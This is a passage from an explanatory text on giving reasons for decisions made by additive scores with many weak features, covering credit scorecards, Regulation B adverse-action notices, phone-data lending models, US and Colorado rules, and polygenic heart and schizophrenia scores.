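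Even so, a notice of this kind has practical value. Anyone can understand "length of residence", and it refers to something the bank has recorded about the applicant. If the bank recorded nine months for someone who has lived in the same house for nine years, he can prove the mistake with old bills and ask for a new score. The notice therefore comes close to giving an intelligible reason, although he still can't argue about whether length of residence ought to matter.

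### How a lender chooses the reasons

The points an applicant gets for each item on a scorecard don't show which items count against her until someone compares them with what other answers, or other people, would have earned. Willis's applicant got 22 points for having no savings account and only 9 for her five years in the same job. The lack of an account still hurt her more, because having one would have earned her 21 more points, while no answer about her job could have earned her more than another 4.

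In 1982 the Federal Reserve Board issued an interpretation on how lenders that used scoring should select their reasons. The current commentary does not require any single method, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant with a reference group, item by item. If the applicant earned p points on an item and the reference group averaged r, the shortfall on that item is

shortfall = r − p

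and the lender reports the items with the largest shortfalls. In one method, the reference group is the applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. In the other, it is all applicants. The lender may use a different method if the results are substantially similar to those of either one. There is no fixed number of reasons either, but the CFPB commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

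An applicant scores 142 on a hypothetical scorecard with ten items and a pass mark of 200. His score is 60 points below the average for applicants who only just passed (202) and 74 points below the average for all applicants (216).

| Item | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan repaid | 14 | 36 | **22** | 34 | **20** |
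| Savings account | 20 | 36 | **16** | 30 | **10** |
| Time at address | 12 | 21 | **9** | 26 | **14** |
| Occupation | 14 | 20 | **6** | 19 | 5 |
| Time in job | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Owning or renting | 10 | 12 | 2 | 21 | **11** |
| Income | 9 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Household size | 36 | 37 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Checking account | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Credit cards | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **142** | **202** | **60** | **216** | **74** |

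His four largest shortfalls, compared with people who barely passed, are 22, 16, 9 and 6 points. The lender tells him that the principal reasons were his lack of a repaid bank loan, his lack of a savings account, his time at his address and his occupation. Those four reasons account for 53 of the 60 points, so the list leaves out only 7 points, spread across the other six items.

If the lender compares him with all applicants, the missing bank loan still comes first, but time at address moves up to second, renting comes third, and the savings account drops from second to fourth. His occupation is no longer on the list. The four reasons now account for 55 of 74 points.

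The applicant and the card are the same in both comparisons. Most homeowners in this example pass comfortably, so the people just above the pass mark are mostly renters like him, and renting puts him only 2 points behind them. Comparing him with a group that includes all the homeowners makes renting look like one of his main problems. People who only just passed are also more likely than applicants in general to have savings, which is partly why they passed. So one lender could tell him that his occupation was a principal reason, and another with an identical card could tell him that renting was, with both following an accepted method.

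Even with a copy of the card, the applicant could not predict which list he would get, because the card does not show whom the lender compared him with or those people's average scores. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to him, since it shows what separated him from applicants who got the loan. But if he raised all four items to that group's average and changed nothing else, he would score 195, still 5 points short of passing.

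Despite this ambiguity, the method works fairly well on a scorecard. Two of the four reasons stay on the list whichever group the lender uses, because he lost many points for the missing bank loan and the missing savings account.

 His time at his address appears on both lists as well, so the two lenders would disagree about only one reason in four.

The same procedure fails on the 2,500-feature model. An average defaulter scores 50 points below applicants who only just passed. He falls about 1,020 points short of them on some features and exceeds them by about 970 points on others. His four largest shortfalls add up to about 13 points, little more than 1% of his total shortfall. The four largest shortfalls of an average repayer, whom the lender accepts, also add up to about 13 points. If the lender filled in a notice for each of them, the notices would not show which one it had refused.

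A scorecard also gives the lender wording for the notice. Its items come from an application form, where each has a heading such as "occupation" or "time at present address", so the lender can copy the heading of any item that mattered. A feature computed from someone's phone records may have no heading, and the lender would have to write an accurate, understandable description of it.

Knight (2024) doubts that notices can achieve their purpose under the existing rules when credit decisions draw on a vast and changing set of factors, some with no intuitive relationship to creditworthiness. Knight fears that lenders will have to give up new techniques to comply, with little benefit to consumers, and favours light regulation. The CFPB addressed lenders' use of algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which it has since archived. The method can work even when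 a factor has no intuitive relationship to creditworthiness, since lenders have long been able to give "age of automobile" as a reason. But it needs a few factors that each lose the applicant a substantial number of points, and a name for each of them.

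## Lending on thousands of alternative data points

Alternative data is information from outside the traditional credit file, such as phone records, bank transactions and rent payments. Heavily weighted factors with plain names are harder to find in this data than in traditional credit files. A phone company can compute thousands of facts about each customer's calls and texts, but few of them predict repayment well on their own.

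Lenders want alternative data because many people who would like to borrow have no credit file. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) cites an estimate that two billion people had no bank account. By 2016, more people in Kenya had loans through their phones than through banks or microfinance.

### Predicting repayment from phone records

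Björkegren and Grissen studied 7,068 customers of a phone company in a middle-income South American country. The company had moved them from prepaid service to a monthly bill, which in effect lent each of them about $30 a month. The study counted customers who paid more than 15 days late as defaulters, and 11% defaulted. The company wanted to learn who was risky, so it had made the offer to people with good, bad and missing credit histories. This avoids much of the uncertainty in Willis's scorecard figures about how refused applicants would have repaid. Grissen worked at the time for Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, which develops such scores.

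The records gave the time and length of each call, the time of each text, the other party and the nearest phone tower, typically over 16 weeks, but not what anyone said or wrote. The researchers turned them into 5,541 features in three steps. They listed every event with its characteristics, then counted events for each customer, such as texts per day or minutes spoken with each contact. Finally, they summarised each set of counts by its average, spread, trend, repeating patterns and relation to other counts. One list of daily text counts can yield many features this way, which helps explain why about 4,000 of them measure some kind of variation.

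Björkegren and Grissen chose features that they intuitively linked to repayment. A careful borrower may use the phone more evenly, a monthly rhythm may indicate a salary, and someone whose calls get returned may have friends who can help. The researchers expected such features to stay predictive for longer, and they knew that lenders distrust black boxes.

The features themselves are very different from these hunches. The strongest reported example has a correlation of −0.16 with repayment. It compares the strongest repeating rhythm in the number of texts a customer sent each day with all the other rhythms. The minus sign means that customers with one dominant rhythm repaid less often. This fits poorly with the idea that regular habits indicate a salary, though the measure does not show whether the rhythm is monthly. A lender could truthfully write "your texting followed too regular a pattern"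 on a notice, but I doubt any customer would know how to interpret it.

A correlation of 0.16 is far stronger than any in the 2,500-feature model. If the feature follows a bell curve among both repayers and defaulters, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 in the model. Most of the phone features are weaker, and some are probably worthless. The example from the variation group, how unevenly a customer sends texts, has a correlation of −0.10, which is 3.34 standard errors from zero. Among 4,000 features with no connection to repayment, about three would be at least that far from zero by chance.

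### Which of the models were additive

One of the two main methods Björkegren and Grissen used to combine the features was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. The conversion does not change the order of applicants, so the score is additive. They built the model stepwise, meaning the computer adds or drops one feature at a time and keeps a feature only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. The final formula therefore uses only some of the 5,541 features. They also fitted an ordinary linear regression stepwise, which is additive too.

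The other method was a random forest, which is not additive. It combines the answers of 500 decision trees, each of which sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no questions. Within a tree, the effect of one feature depends on the answers to earlier questions, so the forest has exceptions and interactions that an additive score lacks. It is still transparent in the sense used here, because an engineer can print out every tree.

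The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression on the phone features reached 0.76 and the random forest 0.71, while models that used credit bureau records got no higher than 0.57. The phone scores were about as accurate for customers with no bureau record.

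The 2,500-feature toy model would have an AUC of 0.92. If the phone scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.76 means that repayers and defaulters are about one standard deviation apart. That is half the distance in the toy model, even though the researchers had more than twice as many features. We should expect this if most of the features carry much of the same information.

Those results came from training and testing the models on the same period. When Björkegren and Grissen trained them on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the logistic score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and the forest from 0.71 to 0.63. Repayment rose and fell from week to week, and the models had partly learned to recognise the week. If a public holiday changed everyone's texting just when the company signed up an unusually bad batch of payers, the model would treat holiday texting as a sign of poor repayment.

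The researchers built new versions that learned only from differences between people who had switched plans in the same week. These versions started with lower scores than the originals. On later customers, the forest rose from 0.62 to 0.64, and the linear model fell from 0.63 to 0.59, a smaller drop than the original linear model's. The comparison is rough because there was only one later period to test on. Still, the company could truthfully tell a refused customer that the rhythm of his texts was a principal reason, even when that rhythm mostly reflected the date he applied.

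With the researchers' most cautious version of the score, the riskiest fifth of customers were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. If the company had used it to accept the safer half of the customers with bureau records, 8.3% of those accepted would have defaulted, against 9.7% with the bureau's score. About 12% of that whole group defaulted, which implies a default rate of around 16% in the rejected half, so roughly five out of six of the people refused would have paid. This is normal in lending and does not make the score a bad one, but most of those people have a good complaint and would like something specific to base it on.

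### Short lists and private models

A lender can use alternative data without collecting thousands of variables. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) used about ten variables recorded when people visit and register on a website, such as the type of device, the time of day and whether the customer's name appears in the email address. With more than 250,000 observations, these variables predicted default at least as well as a credit bureau score, and did about as well for people who had no such score.

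Their main method was logistic regression, so this score is also additive, and its variables would all fit on one page. A lender could use the ordinary ranking method and tell an applicant that the main reasons were his device and his email address. He would understand the words and could check the facts, but he might reasonably ask what his email address has to do with paying his debts. The score is nonintuitive but not inscrutable, like "age of automobile" on a scorecard.

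People who are told about such variables can change them. An applicant who learns that his email address counts against him can open a new account without becoming any more likely to repay. Björkegren and Grissen worried about this in their own setting and recommended features that are hard to fake, such as spending and travel. They also noted that the complexity of the final model affects how easily people can game it. Meehl's supporters had claimed that test items with no evident meaning were hard to fake too. The risk of gaming gives lenders a respectable motive for withholding the information that a refused borrower wants.

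Protecting a customer's privacy can also make it harder for the bank to give him reasons. Björkegren and Grissen suggested that a phone company could protect its customers by giving lenders only a single number and keeping the features to itself. The bank would then never learn about the customer's movements or calls, but it also couldn't inspect the score, and it would depend on the phone company for any reasons it put on a notice.

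Upstart, an American company whose models assess applicants for car loans, home loans and other credit, is open about results. It told shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report* that its business grows when its models get better at separating and calibrating risk. Late in 2025 it added people who had applied but never borrowed through it to its training data, by matching them with similar loans they took elsewhere, which is a sensible way to find out how refused applicants would have repaid. For its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart simulated approvals and interest rates for all its 2025 applicants, once with its own model and once with a benchmark meant to represent traditional lending.

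A comparison of this kind can show that a model approves more people or charges them less, but an applicant can't use it to find out what went wrong with his own application. He would need the features and weights, or at least an honest summary of them, and a company that competes on the quality of its models has little reason to publish them. Likewise, only the phone company had its customers' records and could run the score. People who call a lender's model transparent usually mean that the lender can inspect it.

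### Four reasons out of 2,500

Suppose a lender fully discloses the 2,500-feature model. The average defaulter misses its cut-off by 50 points, which is one standard deviation of the total, so we can count his shortfall as 1.

On a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. Each feature's standard deviation is one fiftieth of the total score's, so the 2,500 contributions to his score, ignoring sign, add up to about 2,500 × 0.8 ÷ 50 = 40 standard deviations of the total score. About 20.4 of these lower his score and about 19.4 raise it.

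His four largest minuses total about 0.26, compared with about 0.25 for an approved applicant one standard deviation above the cut-off. Someone who saw both lists, with the amounts, and guessed that the refused applicant had the larger total would be right about 55% of the time.

The names of the features would not help him guess either, because each of the 2,500 is about as likely as any other to appear on a notice. Fewer than one in a hundred pairs of refused applicants would share a reason, and after a thousand refusals the lender would have cited around 2,000 different features. Each notice would be accurate, because the four features it listed did lower that applicant's score the most. The lender might fairly reply that a refusal like this has no principal reasons, but the regulation requires the lender to state some.

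One obvious remedy is to combine the features into groups and report the groups that cost the applicant most. This helps even if the lender forms the groups arbitrarily:

| What the lender reports | Four largest minuses, refused | Four largest minuses, approved | Chance that the larger total belongs to the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 single features | 0.26 | 0.25 | about 55% |
| 250 groups of 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 | about 65% |
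| 25 groups of 100 | 1.30 | 0.98 | about 85% |

With 25 groups, the refused applicant loses more on his four worst groups than his total shortfall, because he gains some of it back on the others. The list of reasons now looks rather like one from a scorecard.

The lender still has to explain what each group means. The applicant might be 16 points behind in one of his four worst groups, on the original scale, where his total shortfall is 50. He loses about 48 points and gains about 32 across that group's hundred features. If he asks why he did badly in the group, the answer is again a sum of many small contributions, though from fewer features.

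A name for a group of features can still be informative if the features share more than a label, as a hundred weak signs of irregular income would. "Irregular income" is a better explanation for an applicant than "text messages", which shows only where the lender looked, not what it found. A notice that cites a credit report but not the debts on it has the same fault.

There may also be several reasonable ways to group the features. Björkegren and Grissen sorted theirs by mathematical type, such as periodicity, slope and variance. That suits a statistician, but a lender writing to customers would more likely sort them by calls, texts and travel, or by what they might indicate, such as income or social ties. Each arrangement could put different groups at the top of the same customer's list. The choice of grouping, like the choice of reference group, could therefore change a notice.

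A score built from real lending data should be easier to explain than the toy model, because the features overlap and some are much stronger than others. In the phone study, the stepwise logistic score used only some of the features but beat the forest, which could use all of them, by 0.76 to 0.71. On later customers the forest did slightly better, 0.63 against 0.60. So the company may not have needed thousands of features to predict well. But the study covered only 7,068 people, at one company and with one kind of very small loan, and a lender with millions of customers could find uses for many more weak features.

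When twenty features measure nearly the same thing, a stepwise procedure also tends to keep one or two and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample could lead it to keep others. A customer might learn that the problem was the gap between his busiest texting days and his typical ones, when another measure of unevenness would have served almost as well. The notice would name the right feature for that model, but it would be more useful to tell him about the unevenness. To do that, someone at the company would first have to notice what these features have in common.

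### The CFPB's circulars and the law after them

In 2022, the CFPB, an American regulator, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that their duty to give specific and accurate reasons was the same whether they used machine learning or older methods. As ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, a lender could not excuse itself by saying that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

The circular was aimed at lenders who could not work out what had moved a score. A lender with an additive score does not have that excuse, because it can rank every feature's contribution by size within seconds. The circular did not address what the lender should do when no feature in that ranking stands out.

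The second circular, 2023-03, concerned the wording of the notice. Lenders had been copying reasons from a checklist on the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB said that a lender with a complex model may not rely on that checklist when the reasons on it do not accurately or specifically describe why it refused someone. For example, a lender that refuses a customer because of his texting habits must state that reason instead of ticking "length of employment" as the closest option.

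The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders lost an official interpretation of the law, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still impose the duty that the circulars interpreted.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself in April 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's guide, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. The agency removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. It also narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants and put new conditions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July.

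The loss of the effects test still matters here. Anyone can collect a score's results and compare how often it turns down different groups, without understanding its weights. For a score made of thousands of weak features, that may be a better check than asking for reasons, because any unfairness could be spread thinly across them. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a report in the trade publication PYMNTS, describes a Federal Reserve warning that alternative data such as rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. It adds that when a lender refuses a borrower because of his rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

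The courts may still restore the test. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers thought it unclear whether judges would accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the agency over the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs.

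### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has gone further than Congress in regulating automated decisions. In 2024 it passed a law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and in May 2026 it replaced those provisions with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance and health care, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

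It applies when software produces a score or other output that materially influences a decision. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The company must also explain how to request the software's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person so.

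An applicant could receive all of this and still not know why the lender refused him. A notice that said "Our software scored your application using phone and bank records from these two suppliers" would cover much of what the Colorado statute requires without giving a reason for the refusal. A lender that sends the federal notice does not have to send another if the federal notice also covers what Colorado law requires. Lenders would therefore still give reasons mainly because Regulation B requires them.

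The state's draft rules, which the Colorado Attorney General's office filed on 11 August 2026 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), would have closed this gap for every kind of decision the law covers. They required companies to describe the principal reasons for the outcome. The law blog Byte Back (2026) noted that a generic reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, and lawyers at Seyfarth read the draft the same way. The draft's language is almost word for word that of Regulation B, so companies would have the same difficulty naming principal reasons when no feature matters much.

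Colorado has now adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the rules cover automated decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. If the final rules keep the draft's wording on reasons, employers and landlords in Colorado will have to give reasons for adverse decisions, as American lenders have done since 1977.

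Senate Bill 26-189 exempts calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and involve no machine learning. A bank clerk who totals Willis's nine items in a spreadsheet may therefore be exempt. The law would cover a lender that used machine learning to set 2,500 weights, even though the lender could do the final sum in the same spreadsheet.

A refused borrower may get more from two other rights in the law than from any list of reasons. One is the right to have incorrect personal data corrected, though this doesn't cover the score or prediction itself. If the phone company has mixed up his records with his brother's, he can have the error fixed without knowing what any feature means. But in the 2,500-feature model, correcting one ordinary mistake would rarely change the result.

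The borrower can also ask for a human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the available relevant evidence, and may not simply defer to the software's output. The statute also entitles the reviewer to enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score, but not to the weights. When a score is built from thousands of weak features, that information would be little help, so the reviewer would have to form a separate judgement from the borrower's income, debts and payment record. If the reviewer then refuses him because his rent takes up most of his pay, he will have a reason he can dispute, but it won't explain the score.

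## A heart disease score built from millions of genetic variants

Anyone can download the weights of a well-known heart disease score that Amit Khera and colleagues published in 2018. The complete file is in the PGS Catalog, a public database of polygenic scores. The score is a weighted sum of 6,630,150 genetic variants and predicts coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries that causes most heart attacks. A patient who had her own genetic data could use the file to check her score. Reading all the weights aloud, at one per second without a break, would take her about eleven weeks.

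### From association study to score

A typical variant can be one of two DNA letters. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the letter geneticists choose to count.

The weights come from a genome-wide association study, in which researchers compare how often each DNA letter occurs in people with and without the disease, at millions of positions. The comparison doesn't require knowing what a variant does in the body. Patel and Khera (2022), in *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease*, describe the output as a table of each variant's effect size per copy, direction and statistical significance. Hathaway and McKinley chose MMPI statements in much the same way, comparing answers instead of letters.

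In a disease score, each weight usually starts as the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. If each extra copy of a letter multiplies the odds of disease by 1.04, the weight is ln 1.04, or about 0.039. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so these weights work in an additive score whose features are the number of copies of each letter.

Suppose a score uses only three variants, with odds ratios of 1.04, 1.02 and 0.97, and a patient has 2, 1 and 1 copies. Her score is 0.078 + 0.020 − 0.030 = 0.068, so her odds are about 7% higher than those of someone with none of these variants. These effect sizes are realistic. Patel and Khera count more than 240 independent variants linked to coronary disease, and one copy typically changes the risk by less than 5%.

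The total has no natural unit, so a clinic reports it as a percentile of a reference population, whose totals form a bell curve.

If researchers tested a million variants unrelated to a disease at the usual 5% level, about 50,000 would pass by chance. Geneticists therefore treat an association as established only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in twenty million tests. Early scores used only variants that met this standard. Researchers later found that including weaker associations often improved prediction, even though many of those associations were due to chance. They now try several cut-offs, keep the one that predicts best, and check the finished score on people whose data weren't used to build it.

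### Fisher's model and the schizophrenia score

Geneticists had the theory behind these scores long before they could read DNA. *Polygene Risk Scores* (Woodward and Kendler, 2023) describes two schools of research in the early twentieth century. One studied Mendel's discrete units of inheritance, while the other measured smoothly varying traits and the correlations between them. In 1918 Ronald Fisher, whose discriminant analysis Durand later applied to loans, showed that the two approaches were consistent. If a very large number of genes each add a very small amount to a trait, Mendel's rules produce the smooth distributions that the second school had assumed.

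If a single gene with two versions determined height, and each copy of one version added the same amount, there would be only three heights. With a thousand such genes, each copy adding about three millimetres, heights would form a bell curve like the one in real populations. Fisher showed this without identifying any of the genes. Breeders began using polygenic prediction on plants and animals in the 1940s, and the dairy industry still uses it to increase milk yields.

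Medical geneticists spent the 1980s and 1990s looking for a few genes with large effects on common diseases, mostly without success. In 2009 the International Schizophrenia Consortium published the first major report of a polygenic score for a human disease, *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia that overlaps with bipolar disorder*. It compared 3,322 patients with 3,587 other people at up to a million variants, and inferred the DNA letters at other variants nearby. Only one variant met the strict standard of statistical significance, and Woodward and Kendler write that this disappointed the researchers.

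The consortium then tested whether thousands of variants mattered together, even if it could not identify them individually. It selected 74,062 variants that overlapped little with each other, and in one analysis it took the weights from the men in the study and tested the score on the women. It included any variant whose frequency differed between patients and others by an amount that would arise by chance less than half the time. This threshold was so loose that about 37,031 variants would have passed even if none had any connection with schizophrenia, and 37,655 passed.

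Yet the women with schizophrenia had higher scores on average, and the score explained about 3% of the variation in who had the illness. In a separate American sample of European descent, a score built from the whole study explained 3.2%, a result extremely unlikely to have arisen by chance. The method works because a variant with no connection to the illness is as likely to raise a new patient's score as to lower it, so the useless terms largely cancel and the small effects of the useful ones remain.

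Three per cent is a small effect, implying that patients scored on average about 0.3 standard deviations above other people, compared with a gap of 2 standard deviations between the groups in the 2,500-feature lending model. The consortium said that its scores had little value for predicting an individual's risk. Later studies with nearly 80,000 patients raised the figure from 3% to over 7%. The score did capture something about psychiatric illness in particular, since it was also higher in people with bipolar disorder but did not differ detectably in people with six other diseases, including coronary disease.

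The consortium wrote "score" instead of "risk" because it could not distinguish the minority of true risk variants from the rest, or say how large that minority was. In its simulations, the results fitted both a model in which about 6% of the variants were linked to a cause of schizophrenia and one in which all of them were, with smaller effects. Seeing every weight would therefore not have told a participant which parts of her score had anything to do with schizophrenia.

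### The 2018 coronary score

Khera and colleagues tested their heart score on 288,978 participants in UK Biobank, a study that links the genetic data and medical records of half a million British volunteers. They divided the participants into a hundred equal groups by score, and found coronary disease in 0.8% of the lowest group and 11.1% of the highest. According to Patel and Khera, each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds of coronary disease by 1.72 in people of European ancestry, and 8% of people had three times the risk of everyone else.

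Older scores did worse on the same participants. With a score of 50 variants, the share with disease ran from 1.4% in the lowest group to 5.9% in the highest, and with 49,310 variants it ran from 1.0% to 7.2%. The improvement came from larger studies to supply the weights as well as from longer scores. Still, the 50-variant score separated people fairly well, whereas ten features from the 2,500-feature lending model were almost useless. Some genetic variants are clearly stronger than others, which should make this score easier to explain than the lending model.

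The threefold figure is an average over a group. Someone at the cutoff for the top 8% is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so her odds are 1.72 to the power of 1.4, or about 2.1, times those of a person with an average score. People further above the cutoff have more than three times the odds of the rest and raise the average.

Suppose a clinic had to give this patient the principal reasons for her result, as an American lender would. The best candidate for a principal reason is a stretch of chromosome 9 called 9p21, which geneticists linked to coronary disease in 2007. *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease* (Adejumo, Obielodan and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in risk at 25–30% for each copy of the risk version. If the patient has two copies and the average person has about one, 9p21 could account for 0.4 to 0.5 of the 1.4 standard deviations, a substantial share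 comparable to a bad item on a scorecard. Most of the other known variants would each contribute less than 0.1 standard deviations per copy.

So the clinic could truthfully put 9p21 at the top of the list, but "9p21" is the name of a place on a chromosome. It shows where geneticists found a difference, much as "text messages" shows where a lender looked. The risk version is also common, so many people with low scores have two copies too. After 9p21, the clinic would soon be listing small contributions, most of which it couldn't connect to anything in the patient's body. Patel and Khera report that only about one in ten of the variants firmly linked to coronary disease relates to a known risk factor such as cholesterol or blood pressure. Some researchers have sorted the variants in diabetes scores into biological groups, which might give a clinic better names to use.

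### A patient with one damaging mutation

Another patient has about the same average risk, for a reason her doctor can explain briefly. The LDLR gene carries the instructions for a receptor that removes LDL cholesterol from the blood. One of her two copies is damaged, so cholesterol stays in her blood and builds up in her artery walls. She has familial hypercholesterolaemia, which can also result from variants of the APOB gene that alter how its protein works, or variants of the PCSK9 gene that make its protein overactive.

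*Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions* reports on a study of these three genes in 6,432 people with coronary disease and 6,420 without. A laboratory geneticist judged each variant without knowing who had the disease. Variants that cause the condition were found in 43 of the patients (0.67%) and 13 of the others (0.20%). After adjustment for age, sex and ancestry, carriers had 3.21 times the risk, but because there were only 56 of them, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 6. *Multiomics for Risk Stratification in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review, cites risk increases of up to thirteenfold in carriers, who also have high cholesterol.

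The patient with the mutation has a reason she can understand. She can follow it from the gene to the artery, and she can test it, because it implies that her LDL cholesterol should be high. If a blood test shows that it is normal, she has good grounds to question whether the explanation applies to her. Her brother can take a test for the same mutation, and her doctor knows what to treat.

The patient with the high score has nothing comparable to check, and her cholesterol may be ordinary. In the studies that Patel and Khera cite, heart scores had a correlation of between 0.01 and 0.03 with the risk estimate from a standard American calculator, which uses blood pressure, cholesterol and similar facts. The correlation is low partly because the calculator depends heavily on age, which is unrelated to inherited genes. Even so, a doctor could not use a high score to identify a problem in the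 patient's blood tests.

Doctors should not use only mutations they can explain, because 6,389 of the 6,432 people with coronary disease had none of these variants. Patel and Khera calculate that the 2018 score finds twenty times as many people at threefold risk as a search for familial hypercholesterolaemia does.

The mutation also only partly explains what will happen to a carrier. Among carriers, the estimated chance of developing coronary disease by age 75 ranged from 17% to 78%, depending on the polygenic score, and carriers in the lowest fifth of scores had a risk close to the population average. If two sisters have the same LDLR mutation and only one falls ill, their doctor can use the mutation to explain why both were at risk, but may need the score's millions of small weights to explain why only one became ill.

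### Why a visible weight is not an effect

For most variants, it is wrong to read a weight of 0.039 as the amount that one letter adds to the risk of disease.

When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the two chromosomes of each pair swap long stretches of DNA, so letters that sit close together usually stay together for many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. If a letter that damages arteries sits beside a harmless one that nearly always accompanies it, both will be more common in patients with coronary disease, and the association study will give both an effect size. Often the researchers have not measured the harmful letter directly.

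Woodward and Kendler report that in two large studies of depression and schizophrenia, researchers could identify fewer than 10% of the associated variants as likely causes. The rest may only indicate which regions of the genome contain causes.

Neighbouring variants can also make a score count the same effect more than once. Suppose people always inherit ten letters together and only one of them affects the arteries, adding 0.04 to the log-odds for each copy. In the association study, all ten appear to add 0.04. If a score used the study's weights unchanged, a person with one copy of each letter would get 0.40 instead of 0.04.

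One solution is to keep the variant with the strongest association and drop its neighbours. Here the ten are tied, so the survivor is arbitrary, and it receives the full 0.04 whether or not it does anything. Another solution is shrinkage, which keeps the neighbours, takes account of how they overlap, and pulls the weights towards zero. Adejumo and colleagues name two widely used methods of this kind, LDpred and PRS-CS. In the example, the data require only that the ten weights add up to 0.04. A common type of shrinkage prefers the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares, and that means sharing the amount equally:

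| How the builders treat the ten variants | Weight on the letter that affects arteries | Weight on each of the other nine | Total for one copy of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one, and happen to keep the harmful letter | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Keep one, and happen to keep a harmless letter | 0 | 0.04 on one, 0 on eight | 0.04 |
| Shrink and share equally | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The harmful letter does the same damage in every row. A patient's total is also the same in every row, so all the sets of weights would score equally on any test of predictive accuracy. In real data most overlaps are partial and the shares are uneven, but the weight on a letter still depends on its neighbours and the builders' method as well as on anything the letter does. Shrinkage can also give a score millions of terms when far fewer variants affect the disease.

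The schizophrenia scores provide some empirical evidence of this. The consortium's European weights explained 3.2% of the variation among Americans of European descent but only 0.4% among African Americans. Differences in how common the variants are account for part of the gap. But people of African and European ancestry also differ in which letters tend to occur together, and a weight on a marker predicts less well in people in whom the marker and the cause occur together less often. According to Patel and Khera, about 80% of the available association data comes from people of European ancestry, and heart scores also predict less well in everyone else.

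Woodward and Kendler say that a good polygenic score "tracks" causes, meaning that it correlates with the disease because of real genetic causes, without being one of those causes or identifying them. They define a cause by an imaginary experiment. Geneticists randomly assign a population to two groups at conception and change one DNA letter in one group, leaving everything else the same. If the groups later get the disease at different rates, the letter is a cause. Changing a letter that merely sits next to the harmful one would make no difference.

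The same experiment shows why the total is not a cause either. Many different edits could raise someone's score by 0.08. Editing the DNA letters that act on the arteries would also raise the risk, while editing their harmless neighbours would raise the score by the same amount without changing the risk. Raising the score by 0.08 therefore has no single effect on risk.

Pierrick Bourrat, whom Woodward and Kendler quote, reads the associations more generously than they do. He holds that when a variant is strongly associated with a disease, we can conclude with some confidence that the variant itself is partly responsible, and that larger samples, different populations and better statistics reduce the danger of error. Studying several populations does help, because a marker and its neighbour may no longer be inherited together in one of them, but a larger sample from the same population only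 measures the misleading association more precisely. Woodward and Kendler's view is therefore more convincing, at least for the scores that clinics would use today.

Even a complete list of the variants that affected a patient's score would therefore not be a list of what threatens her arteries. A lender that cites "length of residence" refers to a fact about the applicant that it counted against him. When a clinic cites a variant, the patient does carry it, but it may be harmless.

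### When the total tracks the family home

A score can be useful even if every variant in it is only a marker, as long as the total tracks the patient's own biology, though sometimes it partly tracks something else.

Geneticists have built polygenic scores for how many years people spend in education. Individual variants have tiny associations with schooling. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Serpico, 2023) cites a study in which the effect of one copy of a variant corresponded to 1.7 weeks. A later score, built from data on more than three million people, explained 13% of the variation in education in new people of similar ancestry. That is high for the field and four times the figure for the first schizophrenia score.

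The figure falls considerably when researchers compare brothers and sisters. Parents pass on genes that may also affect how they raise their children. If some variants are slightly more common among people who read to their children, a child who inherits them will tend to have a higher score and to grow up with more books. The association study then measures the effect of the books along with any effect of the child's own genes. Family wealth can have the same effect if, for historical reasons, it is correlated with certain ancestry. Siblings have the same parents and home, so neither can explain a difference between their scores.

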